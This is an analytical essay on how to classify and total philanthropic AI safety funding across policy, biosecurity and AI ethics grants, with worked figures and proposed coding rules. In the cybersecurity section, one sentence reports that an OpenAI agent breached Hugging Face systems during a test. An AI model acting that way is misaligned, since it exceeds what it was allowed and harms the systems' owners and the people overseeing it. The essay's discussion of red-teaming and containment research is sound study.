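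In July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced an Emerging Technology and Security Initiative that aims to give $100 million through 2031. It builds on the foundation's earlier Cyber Initiative and covers AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Counting all of it as AI policy would add about $20 million a year, which is plainly too much. One of the foundation's recent grants, $2.5 million to the Hoover Institution, funds planning for technological surprises in fields that include energy and space. Hewlett also describes the initiative as focused on near-term solutions, so many of its grants will probably fail the narrow rule even when they concern AI.

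Searching by label would also give a misleading history of CSET's funding, showing $101.9 million awarded by August 2021 and little afterwards. CSET's list of donors for 2025 doesn't include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. The largest gifts it received that year, of at least $1 million each, came from Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. A total of philanthropic funding would leave out the corporate gifts on the list, such as those from Apple, NVIDIA and the defense contractor Leidos.

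### Three ways to rule on policy grants

Counting all AI policy grants is the simplest option. It requires little judgment and treats funders alike, but it includes work that doesn't aim to prevent harm. For instance, CSET plans to study the hurdles that keep the US military from using AI. Removing those hurdles may be good policy, but its main purpose isn't safety, so a grant for that study wouldn't count even under the broad rule.

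Coefficient Giving's own programs show how broadly this ruling could apply. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call in which the funder expected to spend $10–30 million on how AI affects health and well-being, especially in poorer countries. The call covers policy development and field-building, and grants don't need a link to global catastrophe. Some may deal with harms from AI, while others will try to spread its benefits.

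A second ruling would count policy work only if it has a stated link to catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving set a similar limit for applicants in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, its call for AI governance projects. The call covered six areas:

- technical tools for governance
- government policy
- policies for leading AI companies
- international agreements
- law
- strategic analysis of threats

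It excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". This limit is useful because it is based on the work's likely importance rather than its topic. A project on liability law could qualify or not, depending on which harms it addressed.

An outsider can't apply the limit as well as the funder can. Staff at Coefficient Giving read a full proposal and talk to the applicant, while an outsider may see only two sentences about the grant. Longterm Wiki's copy of a 2025 record, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, lists $11.5 million for a think tank that works on AI standards, computing and international governance. The description mentions catastrophe only in its label. The grant probably qualifies, but an outsider would have to read the think tank's publications to find out.

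The funder also supports people who may not care about catastrophic risk. In its earlier account of its governance grants, Open Philanthropy said that much of the work it funds deals with more immediate issues, and that it doesn't require grantees to share its interest in transformative AI (AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution). A strict test of grantees' stated aims would therefore exclude some grants that the funder made entirely because of catastrophic risk. The call also provides little evidence about recent grants, because it closed in January 2026, when the funder moved staff time toward finding projects itself.

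The 12 policy grants described above to CSET (except the biosecurity grant), the SAFE AI Forum Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy total $120.2 million if all AI policy counts as AI safety. If the grant's own record must name a catastrophic danger as a main reason, only CSET's launch grant counts, at $55.0 million. The total is $113.9 million under a more generous reading that accepts Open Philanthropy's later CSET grants as extensions of the first and assumes that the other two organizations' own publications supply the link to catastrophic danger.

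Open Philanthropy's share of these grants is 94% if all AI policy counts and almost exactly 100% under either version of the catastrophic-risk test. The sample is built around CSET, so these percentages don't measure the whole field, but they show the direction of the effect: requiring a stated link to catastrophic risk removes mostly other funders' money.

The third ruling is to report governance as a separate line. This leaves open which grants are AI safety, but it lets readers see how much funding depends on the answer. It also makes the figures easier to compare with the funder's own totals, which may leave governance out. Governance funding may well grow, because Coefficient Giving recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

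A separate line works best if the counter still applies the narrow and broad rules within it. The codebook could put it this way:

- List every AI policy grant on the governance line, with its topic and the funder's label.
- Count it under the narrow rule if the funder's published reasons for that grant, or the grantee's account of the work, make catastrophic risk the main purpose.
- Count it under the broad rule only if it mainly concerns other harms from AI.
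- Leave it out of both totals if it mainly helps a government or industry adopt AI or compete.
- Use lower and upper bounds for general support to a think tank that does several of these.

CSET's launch grant counts in full under the narrow rule because the funder explained at length that it was worried about accidents, arms races and first strikes. A new center has no earlier work to check, so the funder's reasons are the best evidence of what the money was for. The strongest reason for doubt is that CSET's own goals, listed on the same page as the funder's explanation, are to assess technology, brief policymakers and train staff.

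By 2021 CSET had published more than 120 reports, so its work is better evidence for the later grants. These should have a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of the full $46.9 million. Hewlett's $575,000 in support for the whole center should be treated the same way. Otherwise, the same work would count when one foundation paid for it but not when another did. Hewlett's $5 million for CyberAI should count only under the broad rule. Its 2022 description mentions risks to strategic stability (roughly, the conditions that keep nuclear powers from attacking each other) only as one topic in a long list.

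CSET's research priorities for 2026 are a poor basis for replacing the bounds with a weight. One of the four priorities is the security and governance of the most advanced AI, so weighting them equally would count a quarter of the 2021 grants and add $11.7 million. But the priorities aren't budgets, and they describe plans made five years after the grants.

Open Philanthropy published rough weights for 37 early grants, based on how much of each supported AI governance. It put 22 of them above 90%, including CSET's launch grant, and 11 below 35%, with four in between. The weights separate governance from a grantee's other work, such as technical research, but they don't separate catastrophic risk from other policy topics. A rating of "over 90%" therefore doesn't justify giving CSET a weight of 0.9 under the narrow rule.

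The funder's estimates are more useful for deciding how much of a mixed grant belongs on the governance line. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2018 renewal, presumably the $12.25 million award discussed earlier, is in the group below 35%, so at most $4.3 million of it belongs on that line. The funder called these estimates guesses, but they are still better than an outsider's.

CSET makes grants as well as receiving them. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a program that funds technical research, including a nonprofit's work on letting outsiders examine a company's AI models without exposing private data. As with BlueDot's regrants, the total should include that money only once.

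### Policy fellowships and advocacy

Fellowships could go on either the governance line or the training line. Coefficient Giving's call offered funding for fellowships, mentoring and courses, including programs for people already working in government. The ruling on training grants still applies, so a fellowship counts in full under both rules if it mainly prepares people to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Such a fellowship should appear only on the governance line, with a tag that lets readers move it to the training line.

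As with other training, whether a policy fellowship counts should depend on the program's subject, even if a fellow placed in a legislator's office spends months on unrelated bills. A fellowship isn't relevant just because its fellows work for the government. The Hewlett Foundation funded a six-week fellowship at Georgetown for congressional staff, but its subject was digital government and the description doesn't mention AI. Staff training inside a think tank needs no separate entry. Former CSET employees had gone to the National Security Council and Congress by 2021, and the center's grants had already paid for their time at CSET.

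Advocacy is harder to count because much of the money may not be in grant records. CSET is an easy case because its *Funding Policy* rules out lobbying and names its larger donors. Other groups combine advocacy with other work. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* lists $1.87 million in general support for an organization that does research, field-building and advocacy to reduce existential risks. The grant counts in full under the narrow rule because all three activities have the same aim, but the record doesn't show how much of it to count as governance funding.

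Some of the missing money comes from donors who follow a large funder's advice. Coefficient Giving told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists might fund projects it recommended, but its database omits most of these grants. The database also omits grants that Coefficient Giving keeps private. Their total for AI safety was unknown, according to an earlier version of Manifund's funder bulletin.

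Some AI policy funding is hard to trace because US nonprofits that lobby heavily often use a legal form that doesn't require them to publish their donors' names. Donations to election campaigns appear in public filings, but they aren't philanthropic grants and belong in a separate note, if they are mentioned at all.

The governance line should say "at least" and leave out the hidden amount, since there is no public figure from which to estimate it. The published share of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is too high if most of the missing grants came from other donors and too low if most were its own.

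## Biosecurity

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, including deliberate ones. Some of it is clearly about AI, such as testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus. Other work, such as stockpiling respirators, would protect people from pathogens designed with AI's help, but also from natural ones.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in 2026 by September. The same person leads its grantmaking in AI safety and biosecurity, but it reports the two amounts separately. Adding biosecurity to its AI safety figures ($168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025) would raise them by 18% and 19%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave much less to biosecurity, about $2.6 million in 2025, based on the midpoint of García's estimate.

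Little of the older money seems to have paid for work on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists 25 grants, many of them from 2023 to 2025. One, $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, has the AI risk label, so anyone who adds this list to a list of AI grants could count it twice. The other 24 grants total $32.1 million, and none has AI in its title. They include $9.1 million in general support for SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which also work on AI. Even counting all of that support as AI funding would make only 28% of the $32.1 million AI-related.

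The share is probably higher now. In its request for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving asks for rigorous evaluations of AI models and for safeguards against their misuse. Anyone who searches only its AI fund could therefore miss grants that are clearly about AI.

### Four kinds of biosecurity grant

Most biosecurity grants can be sorted by asking whether the project would still be worth doing, for much the same reasons, if AI gave no help to anyone making a pathogen. If not, the grant counts as AI safety funding; otherwise, it belongs on a separate biosecurity line outside the total. The answer depends on the work, not the funder's motives. Most grants that count do so under both the narrow and the broad rule, because a severe pandemic would be a global catastrophe.

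Grants to measure whether AI models help people make pathogens are the easiest to include. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records $37,000 to measure how a group of experts performs on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. This grant counts in full under both rules. The experts' score gives researchers a baseline for AI models' scores, and the grant would be pointless if AI posed no biological threat.

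Much larger grants of this kind can come from funders that aren't on the usual AI safety lists. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), Hewlett is paying for research on how well AI benchmark scores track real laboratory ability. That grant is about 90 times the size of SecureBio's. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, is paying for part of a study in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure, some with help from an AI model and others with only the internet. Sentinel Bio's contribution should count too, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies funding the rest, doesn't give the amounts.

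Some benchmarks may count only under the broad rule. For example, the AI Safety Fund paid for a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Some dangerous bacteria, such as anthrax, rarely spread between people, so an attack with them could kill many people without becoming a global catastrophe.

Safeguards on AI tools also count under both rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Faculty AI for automated red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards). The announcement doesn't give the amount, but the AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP* offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project.

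Other borderline grants need closer reading. The California Institute of Technology received a grant in the same round for "AI-driven detection" of certain protein threats. The grant probably counts if those threats are proteins that someone could design with AI, but it doesn't if AI is only the detection tool. Sentinel Bio also funded Epoch AI's dataset of biological AI models. The dataset could help people find models that lack safeguards, but it is also useful for tracking scientific progress.

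The AI Safety Fund's money came from AI companies and from donors such as Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. The $88.3 million figure is therefore slightly too low, because it excludes all $3 million of the fund's money from McAleese's 2024 total.

Grants for screening DNA orders are harder to classify. Companies make DNA to order, and screening checks whether a customer has requested a sequence from a dangerous pathogen. Open Philanthropy recommended $890,000 over three years to the MIT Media Lab for research on secure screening methods. The grant description doesn't mention AI, and screening would be useful even against a skilled attacker who had never used AI, so the grant doesn't count under either rule.

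Newer screening projects mention AI. Manifund's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* gives three reasons for an industry standard: to stop attackers from seeking out a lax supplier, to keep screening up to date with AI, and to limit disruption to useful research. The total also excludes this project because AI is only one of the three reasons. A project to catch sequences that AI had redesigned to evade screening would count. This rule matters most for SFF, because its recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, was 58% of SFF's biosecurity midpoint.

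Among biosecurity grants, those for general pandemic defenses have the least to do with AI. Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* describes a $539,800 grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security for a campaign to add better respirators to the US national stockpile. Another $84,000 went to Blueprint Biosecurity for a workshop in Singapore. Founders Pledge argues that nobody can predict the next pandemic and that respirators protect against both natural and engineered pathogens. That argument doesn't depend on AI, so neither grant counts as AI safety funding.

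### Is all pandemic defense AI safety?

There is a reasonable case for counting grants for respirators as AI safety funding. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* warns that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons, and that advanced AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to cause harm. Safeguards on models won't stop every attempt, especially while so few biological models have any. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba favors defenses that work against all pathogens, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, because an attacker could choose among many. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that societies need to strengthen their preparedness faster than AI increases the risk.

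If AI is now the main reason to expect an engineered pandemic, these defenses reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe, which is very close to the wording of the narrow rule.

But the rule is based on a grant's main purpose, and a respirator's usefulness against AI-designed pathogens is often a side benefit. In April 2020, for example, Open Philanthropy made a $250,000 grant, described in *University of Colorado — COVID-19 Personal Protective Equipment Experiments* (2020). Better equipment might one day protect someone from a pathogen designed with AI, but counting this grant as AI safety funding for 2020 would be strange.

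A supporter of the argument could reply that pandemic defense became AI safety work only once AI became a serious biological threat. Anyone counting grants would then have to choose the year when that happened. Choosing 2026 would add more than $150 million to Coefficient Giving's total for that year and nothing for 2025, so AI safety funding would appear to jump even if the funder bought the same respirators in both years.

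Another possibility is to count a fraction of each grant equal to AI's share of pandemic risk. This seems fairer, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that share. At 10%, Coefficient Giving's 2025 biosecurity grants would add $6.5 million to the total, and at 60%, $39 million. The fraction would also change whenever forecasts did. And some of the risk has little to do with AI. According to the biosecurity call, well-intentioned scientists could cause a catastrophe by creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural bacteria.

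### The same reasoning in cybersecurity and nuclear policy

The argument would count far more money as AI safety funding if it were applied to cybersecurity. AI can help attackers find flaws in software, so almost any work that fixes flaws reduces the harm AI could do. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI's commitment will provide AI tools, training and technical help, starting with operators of essential services in the US. This is company money, but the same commitment from a foundation would add about as much to the AI safety total as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

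In July 2026, during a test, one of OpenAI's agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Research on containing such agents is AI safety under either rule. Studies of how well AI agents can hack also count, although some may count only under the broad rule. Helping a water company update old software is different, because it would be worth doing even if all hackers were human.

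The question used for biosecurity also gives a sensible answer for nuclear policy. Grants to keep AI out of launch decisions count as AI safety funding, but grants to reduce the number of warheads don't. AI might make nuclear war more likely, for instance by giving leaders a false warning or less time to decide. But if that made all work on nuclear risk AI safety, the total would have to include Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and any grant that promotes arms control.

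It is hard to see where the category would end after that. Zaremba compares AI resilience to the hydrants, building codes and fire departments that protect cities from fire. The comparison may describe what societies need, but it would also cover secure power grids and emergency food supplies. A total that included all of them would be a poor measure of how much money goes to making AI safe.

Excluding general defenses can leave out funding motivated by AI. Some funders may pay for these defenses entirely because of AI, and others may give more than they otherwise would. Listing these grants on a separate biosecurity line lets readers who accept the broader argument add them back.

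### Labels that combine the two fields

The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program is the largest program with a label of this kind. It covers biological defense, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, which Manifund found were still unlisted in November. The foundation expects to put $25 billion into resilience and the life sciences in the coming years, so how people counting AI safety funding treat this label could eventually matter more than any other decision they make about biosecurity.

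Without a list of the grants, the $130 million can't go into an AI safety total as a single sum. Model safety grants will mostly count under both rules. Research on harm to young people will count only under the broad rule, and research on how AI can support their development won't count under either. If the foundation divided the money evenly among the four areas, which there is no evidence it did, $32.5 million would count under the narrow rule and up to $65 million under the broad one, plus any biological or cybersecurity grants that qualify.

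The foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to expand an early warning system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, a grant that is public because SecureBio announced it. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) records $3.43 million for the same line of work, under a biosecurity label. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) records another $4 million over three years, which SecureBio could spend on either biosecurity or AI.

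| Grant to SecureBio | Amount | Funder's label | Counted as AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scores on the virology test | $37,000 | AI risk | $37,000 |
| General support | $4,000,000 | Biosecurity | $0 to $4,000,000 |
| Early warning, through Open Philanthropy | $3,430,000 | Biosecurity | $0 |
| Early warning, from the OpenAI Foundation | $17,200,000 | Presumably AI resilience | $0 |

Classifying this money by its label would count $17.2 million of it as AI safety funding, nearly all of it for detecting outbreaks, while classifying it by the work it funded would count between $37,000 and about $4 million. If the foundation's grant to SecureBio was part of the $130 million, at most about $113 million of that sum can count as AI safety funding.

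Grants from OpenAI itself are easy to confuse with the foundation's. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* describes a grant from the company to NTI for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI. The grant's purpose qualifies, but the grant doesn't count because the money came from the company rather than the foundation.

BlueDot Impact's grants are much smaller. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 of them, averaging about $7,200, for work in AI safety or biosecurity. It doesn't publish a total for its newer seed grants of up to $200,000, but all ten projects on its list of ideas for them concerned biosecurity, so biosecurity may not be a minor part of its grantmaking. Reading the largest grants and a random sample of the rest would give a reasonable estimate of AI's share. Until someone does that, the share can be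 reported as lower and upper bounds.

The Transformative AI Fund's label is more useful because the fund supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, most of its grants aim to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and they typically range from $10,000 to $150,000. Its biosecurity grants will probably count as AI safety funding, but someone has to check whether each grant treats AI as the threat or only as a tool, since a project that uses AI to design vaccines could fit the fund's wording. None of the fund's grants were public by November 2026.

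## AI ethics and fairness

AI ethics work deals mostly with harms that AI systems already cause, so almost none of it counts as AI safety under the narrow rule, though much of it does under the broad one. It includes testing hiring software for bias against women, opposing police use of facial recognition, protecting workers whom algorithms schedule and monitor, and helping people appeal automated loan refusals. Researchers in the field usually blame institutions and unequal power for these harms as much as they blame faulty software. As a result, many of the grants pay for advocacy, journalism or community organizing rather than technical research.

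Most funders of AI ethics work are also different from those of AI safety work. They include Ford and MacArthur, two large US foundations that work on many social problems, and Omidyar Network, which gives away money from eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Another is the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The European AI & Society Fund pools foundations' money for civil society groups that try to influence AI policy. But some foundations fund both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation belongs to the largest ethics coalition and also gave to the AI Safety Fund, so a grant can't be classified by its funder alone.

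### Humanity AI's pledge and its grants

Ten US foundations announced the Humanity AI coalition in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year initiative and lists the members as Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and Siegel Family Endowment. The initiative's five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. "Security" here covers topics such as driverless cars and automated lending decisions, whereas Coefficient Giving uses the word for keeping AI models from being stolen.

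The money moves in two ways. Members make their own "aligned" grants, and a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors makes others. The published figures are at very different stages:

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's total for five years | $500 million | Pledge |
| MacArthur's aligned grants | $10 million | Grants announced |
| Pooled fund's first grants, May 2026 | $8 million | Grants announced |
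| Pooled fund's open call | $10 million | Applications due October 21, 2026 |

The grants with named recipients total $18 million, or 3.6% of the pledge. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* gets the same figure by adding a $10 million open call, which had no recipients yet, to the first $8 million. Someone who recorded both that announcement and MacArthur's at face value would count $28 million, including the $10 million open call.

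The other nine members may have made aligned grants of their own, so the 3.6% doesn't show that the coalition is behind schedule. Humanity AI (2026) repeated the $500 million figure when it opened its call for applications in September, but didn't give a running total of grants. The MacArthur Foundation calls the pledge "new investments", but several members already funded this kind of work, and an outsider can't tell which aligned grants they would have made anyway.

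Only grants with named recipients should go into a total. A member's payment into the pooled fund may also appear in that member's database as a grant to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, and including it would count the same money twice. But two grants to the same organization aren't necessarily duplicates. The AI Now Institute received separate awards of $2 million from MacArthur and $500,000 from the pool, and both count.

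Not even all of the $8 million qualifies under the broad rule. Ten of the pooled grants are for $500,000 each, and the eleventh is $3 million for AI Civics, a program led by the research institute Data & Society.

| Recipient | Purpose | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government | Yes |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Civil rights and civil liberties | Yes |
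| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | Accountability and repair for AI harms | Yes |
| TechEquity | Accountability for the technology industry's economic effects | Yes |
| Pulitzer Center | Helping journalists report on AI | Yes |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Analysis and public discussion of AI issues | Unclear |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Research led by communities | Unclear |
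| Partnership on AI | Joint work by companies, academics and civil society | Unclear |
| Student Defense | Guidance for colleges that adopt AI | Unclear |
| AI Civics | Giving communities a say in how AI is used | Unclear |
| Kinfolk Tech | Art and technology for public memory | No |

The pool adds between $2.5 million and $7.5 million to the broad total, depending on how the unclear grants are counted. It adds nothing to the narrow total, because none of its grants has catastrophic risk as its stated purpose.

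Two of these rulings depend on a second description of the grant. The pool's grant to the Pulitzer Center is to help journalists report on AI "with skill, nuance, and impact", which is too vague to settle the ruling. But MacArthur's own $1 million grant to the center supports its AI Accountability Network, whose journalists report on the effects of AI, and the pooled grant presumably pays for similar work. Ford's description of the TechEquity grant is vaguer than the one in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), which mentions holding the industry accountable for economic harms. However, Mellon's version names only nine of the ten smaller grantees, so adding up the grants on its list would give $7.5 million instead of $8 million.

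MacArthur's aligned grants are just as varied. They include $500,000 for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group to build AI infrastructure for civil society. This project uses AI for a good purpose, so it fails both rules. Another grant gives the Washington Center for Equitable Growth $1 million to measure AI's effects on the economy and workers. That work could help prevent harm or simply describe change, so the grant needs bounds.

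The coalition's stated aim is broader than reducing harm. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reported that the foundations wanted to reduce developers' control over the technology. A grant to give communities more power over AI may prevent harm, but it may also help them build AI systems they prefer.

Some grants that sound similar fail the broad rule more clearly. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits exploring how AI can help people get services, support the arts and strengthen local journalism. Grantees may also help people shape how AI is used, but the main purpose is to put AI to use. The round is more than six times the size of the pooled fund's first grants, so it would far outweigh them if it were counted because its description mentions AI and communities.

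### The $27 million fund of 2017

Since at least January 2017, when a group of donors launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, people counting AI safety funding have faced the question of whether to include AI ethics grants. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the fund aimed to apply the humanities, the social sciences and other disciplines to AI development. GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network would each give $10 million, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and investor James Pallotta $1 million each.

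The fund awarded much less at first. Its first round gave $7.6M to nine organizations, with a focus on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. The money went in unequal parts to Harvard, MIT and seven smaller efforts, as MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT* reported.

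Farquhar's count from that year left out near-term AI policy, a rule that excludes most or all of this fund. The effect is large because the field was so small. Farquhar's forecast for 2017, itself a loose guess, was $9.09 million:

| Treatment of the fund | Total for 2017 |
|---|---|
| Excluded | $9.09 million |
| First grants counted | $16.69 million |
| All donors' commitments counted | $36.09 million |

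Counting the $27 million in commitments instead of only the first grants makes the total almost four times as large, even though 72% of that money had not yet gone to a project. Adding the first grants to the commitments would be worse, because it would count $7.6 million twice and raise the total to $34.6 million.

Under the rules used here, the narrow total excludes the first round unless one of the nine grants had a purpose missing from the summary. The broad total should include the work on criminal justice and autonomous vehicles if it aimed to prevent unfair or unsafe decisions. The media grants need closer reading, since a project on AI and the news might be about disinformation or better tools for reporters. Until someone codes the nine grants separately, the 2017 figure should be a range from zero to $7.6 million.

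### Is this work AI safety?

Many researchers would object to an "AI safety funding" total that left out work on ethics and fairness, because they think safety has always covered present harms. In their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that papers directly about existential risk belonged to the smallest of their eight risk groups, so a rule that counts only work on catastrophic risk would exclude most of the research in their sample.

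The review can't show whether researchers regard fairness as part of safety, though, because its search had no term for fairness or bias.

The stronger complaint is that the narrow rule makes the data reflect one community's priorities. McAleese left out fairness, privacy and similar work because it seemed less neglected and less important in the long term. Someone could check whether the work is less neglected, but the claim that it matters less in the long term is a judgment that many effective altruists share and many other people reject. A reader who sees only a chart of "AI safety funding" won't know that this judgment affected the numbers.

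In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe a related criticism that they call the distraction argument. According to this argument, concern about unlikely but extreme risks takes money, talent and attention away from harms that already fall on marginalized groups. If that is right, a definition of safety that omits those harms could make the problem worse by suggesting that they aren't safety problems.

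Defenders of the narrow rule can reply that it measures a distinct effort, and that a merged total would hide changes in that effort. For example, adding one-fifth of Humanity AI's pledge, or $100 million, to McAleese's philanthropic total of $88.3 million for 2024 would more than double the total without any more money going to catastrophic risks, though the two figures cover different years. Merging them would also lower the largest funder's share, although that funder would still dominate the narrower field.

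Recent grant data make McAleese's claim that ethics work is less neglected harder to defend. Coefficient Giving's AI safety figure for 2025 alone, $351 million, is almost 20 times the $18 million in named Humanity AI grants so far. The comparison is incomplete, since other foundations, universities, governments and companies also pay for ethics research, but it gives reason to doubt that ethics receives more philanthropic money than safety. The case for a separate narrow total doesn't depend on which field is better funded, because a distinct effort can be worth measuring even when it has plenty of money.

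Roytburg and Miller also describe what they call the scoping argument, the objection that ethics research's calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague for engineers to act on. This may be a reason to prefer other grants, but it doesn't affect how to code ethics grants, because safety research counts as safety funding even when it produces nothing useful.

Much of the dispute is about who gets to use the word "safety", and separate totals for fairness and catastrophic risk would serve both sides better than a merged one. Critics who argue that catastrophic risk distracts from fairness especially need separate totals. If foundations moved $50 million from fairness to catastrophic risk, a merged total would stay the same and hide the critics' best evidence. Separate totals would show whether funding for one field had grown while funding for the other shrank. They wouldn't prove that one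 field had taken money from the other, since a foundation that funds civil rights may never have considered funding alignment research.

The sensible solution is to list ethics and fairness grants on a separate line, count the qualifying ones in the broad total, and label the narrow total "funding to reduce catastrophic risks from AI" to avoid taking a position on what safety means.

### How separate the two research communities are

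If the same people worked on both AI safety and AI ethics, it would be harder to call AI safety, narrowly defined, a distinct field. Roytburg and Miller tested this with 102,329 papers from 12 AI and language-processing venues between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

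They then linked co-authors among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone.

The 83.1% is less striking than it sounds, because 51% of these authors had a mixed record and the figure appears to leave them out. The three percentages fit together if it does. For every link between a safety author and an ethics author, a rate of 73.5% implies 2.77 links within safety, and a rate of 68.2% implies 2.14 within ethics. The combined share is then:

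(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

So the headline figure probably describes collaboration among the 49% of authors whose papers were all in one field. Those authors keep to their own field. If they had chosen co-authors at random, only about half of their links would have been within it.

Other results in the study are weaker evidence of a divide. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers. In addition, 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between the fields.

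In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review and from 35 research groups and individual authors. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed papers that scored 1 or 2 on both scales as disengaged, and 95.4% of papers fell into this group. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

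"Disengaged" is a fairly broad label that includes papers that mention the other field in passing. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. The scoring is somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their agreement was modest at first (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures aren't an independent check on the model. Scoring errors could easily change the count of 59, but they are unlikely to reduce the 95.4% to a minority.

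AI ethics and AI safety overlap much more in their topics than in their debates, so researchers can study similar problems while ignoring each other's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields working on interpretability, auditing, misuse and the effects of changing data. Among disengaged papers, 17% of the topic categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. The main exception is technical robustness and resistance to attack, which 20% of disengaged papers covered but none of the 59 connecting papers did.

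The studies give rough support for putting the two kinds of work on separate lines. Both use "safety" more broadly than the narrow rule does. Roytburg and Miller's filter accepts a method that makes a language model less likely to produce harmful content, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include work on outliers and noisy data. The studies also compare two research cultures, while the inclusion rules separate catastrophic harms from other harms.

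Papers are also a poor guide to where grant money goes, especially since community organizing or staff training may produce no papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they didn't study the influence of funding, and co-authorship doesn't show who paid for the work. One grant can support work in both fields. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program helped pay for both the 2025 review and the 2026 study under a single grant number, and neither paper fits neatly into one field.

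Matching the funders named in papers' acknowledgments to grant records would show how often one grant supports both AI safety and AI ethics research, but not how the grantee divided the money. For now, the overlap in topics is mostly useful as a warning that search terms such as "interpretability" or "audit" will find grants from both fields.

### Rulings on the border cases

Four kinds of work come up often enough that the codebook should include a ruling on each. In all four, the harm the grant is meant to prevent matters more than the technique or the user.

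| Work | Both rules | Broad rule only | Neither rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Testing a developer's safeguards against loss of control | Testing hiring software for bias | Checking that software meets a buyer's specification |
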